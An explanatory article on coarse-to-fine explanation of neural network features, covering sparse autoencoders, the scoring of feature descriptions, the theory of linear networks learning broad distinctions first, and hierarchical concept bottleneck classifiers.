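# Coarse-to-fine explanation of learned neural network representations

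## What a broad-to-fine explanation of a learned feature is

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers that no programmer chose. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. When researchers find a pattern in the numbers, they often explain it by naming a broad concept that people already have, and then the narrower distinction the pattern draws within that concept. For example, they might say that a pattern responds to dogs, and among dogs to golden retrievers. This is a broad-to-fine, or coarse-to-fine, explanation. Its broad part can be right even when its fine part is wrong or missing, which is easy to overlook.

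### Activations, neurons and features

A network computes in layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form the network's representation of that input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* shows a neuron in an image model that activates strongly on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models too. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, those explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

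Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature is usually modeled as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of weights across many neurons. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) took an image network's representations of two pictures, one of an elephant and one of a pink ball, and added the two lists of numbers. The sum was close to the representation of a picture showing both. Ten further examples gave similar results, but the pictures' raw pixels did not add up this way. By the same arithmetic, subtracting the representation of "ball" from that of "pink ball" leaves roughly a direction for "pink".

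The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, if two neurons are the axes of a plane, the network can represent three features as directions in that plane, 120 degrees apart. At least one neuron must then respond to more than one feature.

If a researcher already has a concept in mind, a linear probe can test whether the activations carry it. The researcher collects activations for inputs with and without the concept and trains a simple classifier on them, typically

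$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation list, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The weights $w$ give a direction for the concept, one kind of concept vector. (A concept vector is any direction in activation space found for a concept, whether or not the concept has a name.) Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google. The probes averaged 86.4% accuracy over four tasks of sorting texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. A successful probe shows that the information is there to read. It leaves open whether the network uses it, and it can only find what somebody thought to look for.

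### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a long list of learned features. An encoder turns the activations into feature strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

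$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ activations and $z$ a much longer list of $m$ feature strengths. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and a feature fires on an input when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The set of features is the SAE's dictionary, and $m$ is the dictionary size. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss small, averaged over many inputs:

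$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The decoder's columns usually have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. Delisle and Tan used this variant, with $k = 64$ and four times as many features as activations.

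The three arrows on the sheet of paper show why sparsity matters. If the encoder measures $x$ along each arrow and only A is present, at strength 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU removes the negative ones, and the SAE recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the SAE recovers the right pair at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, leaving nothing to recover. Overlapping directions do little harm as long as few features are active together. Klindt and colleagues give the general rule from compressed sensing. If at most $K$ of $N$ features are active at once, the number of neurons needed grows like $K \log(N/K)$. Leaving out the constant factor, 50 active features from a million would need about 500 neurons. They add that an SAE's one-step encoder is too simple to reach this optimum.

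SAE features also vary between training runs. When Delisle and Tan retrained their SAEs from different random starting points, only 44% to 68% of the features in a dictionary had a close match in another run. An SAE's features are therefore best taken as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

A parent feature represents a broad concept, such as "dog", and a child feature represents a narrower concept that falls entirely within it, such as "golden retriever". A larger dictionary of features often has several children where a smaller one has a single parent (feature splitting). Sometimes a parent stops firing on instances that a child represents instead (feature absorption).

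### From "dog" to "golden retriever in water"

Suppose a researcher looks at the images on which a feature fires and proposes that it detects dogs. A closer look shows that all the dogs are golden retrievers, so the researcher changes the description to "golden retrievers". The researcher then notices that all the retrievers are swimming or standing in a lake, and changes it to "golden retrievers in water". Each step keeps the previous concept and adds what distinguishes the narrower class.

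*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) does this mechanically. A language model builds a taxonomy, then writes a phrase of three to ten words for each child concept, saying what distinguishes it from its parent. The prompt includes the example "long curved neck and pink coloration", which distinguishes a flamingo from other birds.

Recall and precision show when to stop refining a description. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the description on which the feature fires. A good refinement raises precision without changing recall. When recall starts to fall, the description has become too narrow. The procedure also assumes that the initial broad concept was right. For the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, no refinement of "cat" will cover the cars.

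People often confuse three different claims with this strategy. One is that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so a half-trained network should already tell dogs from cars while it still confuses dog breeds. Testing this requires inspecting the network at many points during training.

A separate claim is that tools can extract features at several levels of detail. For example, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes the same image neuron using different sets of concepts. Depending on the set, the neuron is described as responding to species of birds, coloured birds or particular parts of birds. This result depends on the trained network and the tool, and would hold regardless of the order in which the network learned these things.

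The remaining claim is that people understand a feature better when its description starts broad and then narrows. Only an experiment with people can settle this. One group might read "a dog, specifically a golden retriever" and another just "golden retriever", and the experimenter would compare how well each group predicts the feature's response to new images.

Evidence can seem to support all of these at once. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares an image network trained to sort pictures into 8 broad classes with one trained on 1,000 fine classes. Similarities between concepts in the coarse network matched human judgments better for over 80% of the concepts tested. This result concerns the number of classes in the training task. It does not show the order in which either network learned its distinctions, and the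 comparison did not test whether people could understand a description.

### How researchers score a description

A dictionary can hold millions of features, so language models now write most descriptions and other language models grade them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, in which a judge model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values and 0 when they are no better than chance. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies the same idea to images. It predicts a neuron's activation as a weighted sum, for instance one weight times the probability that the image shows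 a dog plus another times the probability that it shows a pet.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed a test that takes less, called detection. It treats a description as a yes-or-no classifier. The judge uses the description to pick out, from a mix of passages, those on which the feature fires, and the detection score is how often the judge is right. The score depends heavily on which non-firing passages are in the mix.

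In a set of 1,000 images, 10 show golden retrievers, 90 show other dogs and 900 show no dog. A feature fires only on the retrievers, but someone has labelled it "dog". To test the label, a judge uses it to predict whether the feature fires on the 10 retrievers and on 10 images drawn at random from the other 990. The judge correctly answers yes to all 10 retrievers. On average, 0.9 of the 10 random images show a dog, so the judge gets about 9.1 of them right. The score is 19.1 out of 20, or about 95%. If the 10 other images all show other dogs instead, the judge answers yes to everything and scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

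A label that is too narrow, by contrast, misses examples. If 4 of the 10 retrievers are in water, the label "golden retriever in water" misses the other 6 and makes no other mistake in either test.

| Label | 10 retrievers and 10 random images | 10 retrievers and 10 other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | about 95% | 50% |
| Golden retriever | 100% | 100% |
| Golden retriever in water | 70% | 70% |

The overly broad label scores far above the overly narrow one in the easy test, and far below it in the hard test. An explainer model tuned on easy tests would learn to write overly broad labels. Simulation has the same weakness. If one of the 10 random images shows a dog, and activations are either 1 or 0, the label "dog" has a correlation of about 0.90 in the easy test. Over all 1,000 images, the correlation is about 0.30.

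This happens with real features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" gets a high simulation score. According to the paper, such failures grow more severe as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labeled "web development instructions". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, because it responds to one programming language, Dart.

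Scores drop sharply when the examples get harder. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI replaced random passages with passages on which neighbouring features, those with similar directions, fire most strongly, and accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. That drop overstates the descriptions' weakness, because neighbouring features often fire on the same passage and the group had not filtered out the overlaps. Delisle and Tan used only passages on which the feature being described did not fire. For randomly chosen features of Gemma-2-9B, their score fell from 0.833 to 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. This smaller drop is probably more accurate, and it still removes nearly half of the descriptions' advantage over chance.

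Human labellers also tend to write broad labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Some of these may do the same job in different layers, so the figure may overstate how many fine distinctions are missing. But the experts' side notes on these features include finer details that the label omits, such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". McCann proposes, but does not run, a discrimination score that would reward including such details. The judge must tell passages on which the feature fires and a similar feature does not from passages where the reverse holds. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature.

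Harder examples do not solve every problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, no test on that data will reveal that a feature depends on the "Hello". Paulo and colleagues found that showing the explainer the strongest firings leads to descriptions that are too narrow, while sampling across all strengths can lead to ones that are too broad. A high score may also depend little on the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing, a method related to detection in which the judge decides whether marked words fit the description. The software had put more marks on the wrong examples than on the right ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was told how many the wrong examples had, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models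 that read the description. Chen concluded that the level of a score is weak evidence about a description, but did not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

The strictest test of a description is to use it in place of the feature. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaces the features of one network component with activations predicted from their descriptions. It reports that the model's performance suffered before 20% of the features had been replaced. A statistical correction helped, but the result was still no better than switching the component off, mainly because vague descriptions led to predictions that features fired when they did not.

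### Human-legible origin

So far, the broad concept has been one that people already know, such as "dog", and a network trained on photographs sorted by people was likely to learn it too. A representation has a human-legible origin when the network learned it from data or labels that people made and can read, such as labelled photographs or ordinary text. Games that a program plays against itself and raw measurements of nature do not qualify.

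Lacking such an origin might matter because nothing in the training then favours distinctions that people have words for. A feature may fit no broad concept or, worse, may loosely fit one that passes the easy tests. The judge is also a problem, because it is either a person or a language model trained on human text. When a description of an unfamiliar concept scores badly, either the description is wrong or the judge cannot apply it, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

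The forum post *Exploring the coherence of features explanations* contrasts the worry that models use "alien" abstractions with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that different minds studying the same world arrive at similar concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a concept's origin matters less than it seems. The theory of Klindt and colleagues is compatible with either view. It gives conditions under which a network recovers the factors behind its data, but we would have to assume separately that a person could interpret those factors.

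Training a model on text that people can read also doesn't guarantee that its features will form a neat hierarchy of concepts. The same forum post reports a test in which Gemma-2-2B, a language model, was given 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal". The test then checked the published descriptions of the five features that fired most strongly on each animal's name. Although these are familiar concepts, most of the 555 descriptions didn't mention the animal, its class, or animals in general. The matching was crude and missed synonyms, and the test used the model's last layer, where features often have more to do with the next word than with the current one.

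## A small network that learns living things from broad groups to species

For one very simple type of network, a few equations show exactly when and why it learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Researchers became interested in this order because children generally learn broad categories before narrower ones. In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a small neural network to predict the properties of plants and animals, and saw the same order. The network's representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. But a simulation on a hand-made data set doesn't show which aspect of the data or the network causes this order. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) simplified the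 network until they could solve its learning equations.

### Four living things and seven properties

Their network takes the identity of an item as input and predicts the item's properties. It has two tables of weights, $W^1$ from the input $x$ to a hidden layer and $W^2$ from the hidden layer to the output, so the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$$

The network is linear, meaning it has no step such as ReLU between the layers. A single table of weights could compute anything the two tables can, but it would learn differently. After each item, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

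One of the data sets has two animals and two plants. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
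| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and has a strength called its singular value, $s$. Multiplying each mode by its strength and adding the results gives back the original table.

To find the modes, count how many properties each pair of items shares:

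$$C = \begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Every item has three properties, two items from the same kingdom share two, and an animal and a plant share one. The modes' patterns over the items are the eigenvectors of $C$, the lists of numbers that $C$ only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. For the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the eigenvalue is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, (1, 1, −1, −1), it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, (1, −1, 0, 0), it is 3 − 2 = 1, and oak against rose also gives 1. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

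### Why the network learns strong modes first

Let $c$ be the strength with which the first table of weights transmits a mode, and $d$ the strength with which the second does. Their product $a = cd$ is how much of the mode the network has learned so far, and it should end up at $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start small, each mode develops almost independently of the others:

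$$\tau \frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau \frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

Here $t$ is training time and $\tau$ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each table improves in proportion to the current strength of the other. If $c$ and $d$ start out equal, the equations combine into one:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

While $a$ is tiny, the right-hand side is close to $2sa$, so $a$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$. As $a$ approaches $s$, growth stops. The full solution, starting from a strength $a_0$, is an S-shaped curve:

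$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

The time to go from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of the final value is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is nearly inversely proportional to the singular value. With $\tau = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.0001$, the four modes reach half their final strength at these times:

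| Mode | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.61 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.61 |

This order depends on the network having two tables of weights, as well as on the data. In a network with a single table, a mode's strength $b$ follows $\tau\,db/dt = s - b$, where $s$ is the mode's singular value. Starting from zero, every mode reaches 63% of its final strength at $t = \tau$, whatever its singular value, so the network learns the broad and fine distinctions together. With two tables, each mode must build up strength in both, and a mode with a larger singular value does this sooner.

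Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned only the common mode, it predicts the average for every item: 1 for "can grow", 0.5 for "can move" and 0.25 for "can fly". Adding the animal–plant mode corrects most predictions for the salmon, raising "can move" to 1 and lowering "has bark" to 0. But "can fly" rises toward 0.5, because half of the animals in the table fly, and returns to 0 only when the network learns to tell canary from salmon. With the settings above, the prediction peaks at about 0.43 because the modes overlap slightly in time. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake with young children's belief that worms have bones. They prove that such a temporary rise never happens in the network with one table of weights.

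The order also holds for larger family trees. In the generated data, each property starts with a random value at the top of a tree and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so closely related items share most of their properties. The singular values fall from each level of the tree to the next, and the network learns the splits from the top down.

### A strong pattern need not be a familiar category

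In this theory, a broad distinction is a strong one, meaning that many properties vary together across many items. In a tidy family tree, the strongest distinctions are also the ones people would call broad, but in other data they may not be.

Suppose we add four properties to the table. The canary and the rose are bright and fit in a hand, while the salmon and the oak are dull and too big to hold. Counting shared properties again gives eigenvalues of 11, 5, 3 and 1. The eigenvalue of 5 corresponds to the split between the canary and rose and the salmon and oak, and the 3 to the split between animals and plants. The network would therefore learn to separate small bright things from large dull ones before it separated animals from plants. A researcher who inspected it halfway through training, expecting a biological category, would instead find a split by brightness and size.

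Even the original table leaves some room for interpretation, because two of its modes have the same singular value and any mixture of them is equally valid. For example, a mode that contrasts canary and oak with salmon and rose is as valid as one that contrasts canary with salmon. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes a similar case in an artificial data set built from sentences about organisms. The strongest dimension has an obvious name, since it separates animals from plants. The next has no single name, because it separates mammals from other animals but also contrasts two properties of plants, growing roots and reproducing by pollen.

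Saxe and colleagues show that categories in the middle of the hierarchy can also have the largest singular values if they differ sharply enough from one another. Similarly, people learn names like "bird" faster than "animal" or "robin".

### What changes in nonlinear networks and language models

The exact solution assumes a small learning rate and small random starting weights, and doesn't describe a network whose weights already encode substantial knowledge when training begins. In a nonlinear network, the modes affect one another, so there is no general formula for their learning curves. A nonlinear network can still learn broad distinctions before finer ones, as Rogers and McClelland's did.

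Zhao and Thrampoulidis extended the argument to predicting the next word, which is how language models train. They assumed that training can set the representation of each word and context directly, and they used squared error instead of the usual loss. Under these assumptions, the equations of the linear network apply, and stronger concepts are again learned faster. Real language models compute their representations through many nonlinear layers, so the result gives reason to expect that they also learn stronger concepts faster, but doesn't prove it.

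Trained language models have some of the expected geometry. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges words by "is a" relations, to confirm that words close together in the database tend to occur near each other in text. From this they proved that, for an idealized tree, the strongest directions in word representations separate broad branches and the weaker ones separate finer branches. They found the pattern in word2vec, an older method of representing words, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. But they examined only finished models, where the strength of a direction is only indirect evidence of when it appeared during training.

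Following individual features through training gives rather different results. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a crosscoder, an SAE with one shared list of feature strengths and a separate encoder and decoder for each saved copy of the model. This let them recognize the same feature at different points in training. They compared copies of the open model Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects, then calculated each copy's share of the total effect.

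A feature that fires on "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 in the three copies, while one that fires on prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features usually developed from the specific to the general. Early ones responded to particular words or word pieces, such as the "-ans" in "vans", and later ones responded to whole grammatical classes. Similarly, in BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language were replaced by features shared by several.

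This finding may not contradict the theory, because a common word piece is a narrow category but could still be a strong pattern in text. Bayazit and colleagues also selected features for their usefulness in grammar and caution that early features are hard to interpret. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a language model's features start broad and become narrower.

More recent work measures directly when broad categories appear during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the table of weights that turns a language model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. In the Pythia models, this table reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and linear probes can then read broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from its rows. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*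 (2026) finds that in Pythia and another model, OLMo3, knowledge of word forms begins and matures before knowledge of meaning. We can't tell from either result whether a model learns "animal" before "bird", the kind of comparison the theory is about.

Anyone making that comparison would have to choose carefully which part of the model to measure. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When He and colleagues kept the same activations but replaced the output table with the one from the end of training, the result switched to "are". The activations already contained the information, but the model's own output table couldn't yet express it. The order in which a model appears to learn things, judging by its answers, may therefore partly reflect the order in which its output table developed.

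### Training on only eight classes

A network can also be trained on broad distinctions alone. Mehta and Bonner, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, started with about 1.26 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They ran the photographs through an existing network, usually CLIP (trained to match images with captions) or the older classifier AlexNet, and found the directions along which its representations varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along the direction of greatest variation gave two classes, and splitting along each further direction doubled the number, up to 64.

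They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels. Everything except the size of the output layer matched a network trained on the original 1,000 categories.

The labels illustrate the earlier point about strong patterns. CLIP's strongest direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones, which is a familiar distinction, but the second strongest separates large cats from fruit on branches.

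The researchers computed how different a network's activations were for each pair of images, then did the same for brain responses and for a summary of 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. They scored each network by the rank correlation between its differences and those from the brain responses or the judgments. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in agreement with higher visual cortex, both in eight people and in two macaques. They also agreed with the human judgments better than the 1,000-class network and every existing network in the comparison did, including CLIP. A network trained on coarse labels for just 10,000 photographs also beat the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

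The choice of classes matters as much as their number. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values, the trained network agreed with higher visual cortex less than an untrained network did. Eight classes chosen by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) did about as well as the 1,000 categories on the brain data and better on the judgments. With WordNet categories, the advantage appeared on the judgments only with 10 or more classes, and on the brain data only with 57.

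The eight-class result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the labels contain some of what CLIP learned from its own, much larger training set, although the hand-made classes show that this isn't essential. Second, the measure uses each network's activations as they are. When the researchers allowed a linear reweighting of the activations to predict the brain responses, the coarse networks only approached the 1,000-class network at eight classes, and matched it by 32 classes.

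The eight-class network's advantage on 82% of individual concepts is good evidence about broad relations but weak evidence about fine ones. Each concept's score is based on its similarities to all the other concepts, most of which belong to other broad groups. A network could therefore score well by placing dogs near other animals and far from vehicles, even if it confused one breed with another.

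### Human judgments at three levels

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) measured the levels separately by asking 473 people to pick the odd one out of three images. Some sets showed three broadly different things, some showed three things from the same category, and some showed two things from one category and one from another.

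They tested several vision networks on the same sets, before and after additional training called AligNet. For this training, they first applied a linear transformation to one network's representations so that its odd-one-out choices resembled people's. They then used this teacher network to pick the odd one out in a large number of ImageNet triplets, and trained the other networks to reproduce its choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched those of the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%.

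| Images in the set | One person against the majority | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Three things from one category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2 | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 |

The original networks were often excellent at finding category boundaries but poor at judging how broad categories relate. One of them, the standard classifier ViT-B, scored 36.1% when comparing broadly different things, barely better than guessing. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background. After AligNet, the lizard representations were closer to those of other animals.

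The linear network may explain this. A classifier's labels usually treat all categories as equally different, so the label for a spaniel is as different from the label for a terrier as from the label for a truck. In the table of living things, this amounts to deleting the three shared properties. All four eigenvalues are then 1, so the labels no longer lead the network to separate animals from plants first. Any broad grouping has to come from visual similarities between the images. Training on eight broad classes restores some of the shared structure to the labels.

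AligNet restores it in a different way. Its training triplets always contained two images from one cluster and one from another, which emphasized differences between groups and partly explains its success at the broad level. For things within a single category, even the best retrained network remained below the level of human agreement.

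## Image classifiers explained with named concepts at two levels

AligNet brought a network's broad categories closer to people's, but it doesn't identify the visual details the network uses to distinguish bird species. Researchers can instead build a classifier that first scores a photograph for named concepts, such as "curved beak" and "red wing", then chooses a species from those scores alone. Some of these classifiers arrange their concepts in two levels, one broad and one fine. Researchers can also look for concepts inside an ordinary network after it has been trained.

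### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. An encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a prediction:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The label predictor is usually a single table of weights, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction. People can also correct concept scores by hand. If the model fails to detect a curved beak, raising the score for that concept may change the predicted species.

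The standard test for these models is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one annotator recorded which of 312 attributes were present. Few data sets have such labels, so newer models often rely on CLIP, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers. The similarity between the lists for a photograph and the phrase "curved beak" can serve as a concept score.

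### Class names for the image, attributes for its patches

A model that scores the whole image may recognize an elephant and then give high scores to "tusks" and "wrinkled skin" even if neither is visible. To avoid this, the CF-CBM model in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) scores the fine concepts on small patches of the image. It uses CLIP to compare the whole image with the image-level concepts, which are the class names (such as "Arctic fox"), and each of 16 patches with the patch-level concepts, which are attributes.

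At both levels, a binary indicator switches each concept on or off. A small learned layer computes the probability that the indicator is on, and training pulls this probability toward 0.0001, so a concept tends to stay off unless it helps the classification. After training, a concept counts as active if its probability is above 5%.

The two levels are linked, because an attribute can be active only if it belongs to an active class. On CUB, where species share attributes, the combined indicator for attribute $l$ in patch $p$ is

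$$z_{p,l} \propto z^{\text{low}}_{p,l} \sum_h z^{\text{high}}_h\, b_{l,h}$$

Here $z^{\text{low}}_{p,l}$ is the attribute's own indicator and $z^{\text{high}}_h$ is the indicator for class $h$. The number $b_{l,h}$ is 1 if a table prepared in advance lists attribute $l$ for class $h$, and 0 otherwise. Each level multiplies its CLIP similarities by its indicators and makes its own class prediction. The patch level uses each class's highest score across all patches.

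The table below gives accuracy in percent, with the percentage of concepts that were active in parentheses. SUN is a collection of scenes.

| Model | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP representation of the image, no concepts | 81.9 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| CF-CBM, image level | 79.5 (50.0) | 64.0 (47.6) | 77.4 (27.2) |
| CF-CBM, patch level | 73.2 (29.8) | 57.1 (28.3) | 78.5 (15.0) |
| Patch level without the link | 59.6 (58.0) | 42.3 (67.0) | 58.2 (25.6) |

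The link raises patch-level accuracy by 14 to 20 points, and image-level accuracy is only about two points lower than when CLIP's representation is used directly. But the explanations are still long. The image-level explanation of one bird photograph contains about 100 of the 200 species names. CF-CBM goes from the whole image to its parts rather than from a broad concept such as "dog" to a specific one such as "golden retriever", since its image-level concepts are already the classes the model has to choose between.

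Panousis and colleagues used the Jaccard index to check whether the active attributes are the right ones. This is the number of attributes that are both active and truly present, divided by the number that are active, present or both. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model that marks no attributes in a photograph with 30 of the 312 would be about 90% accurate, although its Jaccard index would be 0.

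On CUB, CF-CBM scored 32.5% against the attributes known for each species and 17.6% against those recorded for each photograph. An earlier model with only one level scored 17.2% and 9.5%. A model would score 17.6% if it marked 30 attributes for a photograph that has 30, and 9 of them matched.

Part of this improvement probably comes from the prepared table. Once the model has narrowed down the species, the table restricts it to attributes those species are known to have. The single-level model had to infer these without the table. On SUN, the scores rose only from 26.0% to 28.2% and from 15.7% to 16.8%.

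### A prediction and an explanation at each level

In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that both levels of CF-CBM predict the same labels. Their model, HIL-CBM, predicts a broad class such as "dog" from general features and a narrow class such as "Tibetan mastiff" from specific ones. GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broad classes and listed visual features for the broad classes. For the narrow classes, the researchers reused the features that GPT-3 had listed for LF-CBM, an earlier label-free model with one level. Nobody had to label concepts or say which specific concepts belong to which general ones.

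Two concept layers take the same activations as input, and training makes each concept's score follow CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name. An additional loss encourages both layers to rely on the same region of the image. Another penalizes predicting concepts from different branches together, such as "cat" with "golden retriever".

HIL-CBM reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet's narrow classes, compared with 72.0% for LF-CBM. Giving LF-CBM as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy by only 0.14 points, so vocabulary size doesn't explain the difference. Having two levels isn't enough to improve accuracy, since HIL-CBM also scored 72.0% without its two additional losses. The benefit seems to come from training the levels to agree, though on ImageNet the narrow prediction still fell outside the predicted broad class about 16% of the time.

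In the human evaluation, 50 people rated explanations of 35 ImageNet images on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 and LF-CBM 2.85 for how much the explanations helped people understand the classification. About half of the ratings for HIL-CBM were "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with a third for LF-CBM. Ratings of how accurate the explanations seemed were almost identical to these.

The raters' preference for HIL-CBM is some evidence that people like explanations at two levels. It's weaker evidence that these explanations help people understand the model better, because the raters didn't have to predict what the model would do. HIL-CBM also had additional concepts for the broad classes, so the raters may have preferred it for those concepts rather than for the order from broad to fine.

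### Assigning neurons to a hierarchy

Designers build named concepts into a bottleneck model. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi instead looked for named concepts in ordinary image classifiers, using WordNet as the hierarchy. For each concept, such as "mammal", their method finds the positions in a hidden layer where changing the activations would most affect the network's output for that concept. It then trains a linear probe to distinguish these positions from the background and from positions belonging to other concepts.

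Finally, the method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probe. A neuron's weight alone could be misleading because some neurons are useful only in combination, so the method uses the Shapley value from game theory. It repeatedly picks a random group of other neurons, randomizes the activations outside the group, and measures how much the probe's output changes when the neuron joins the group.

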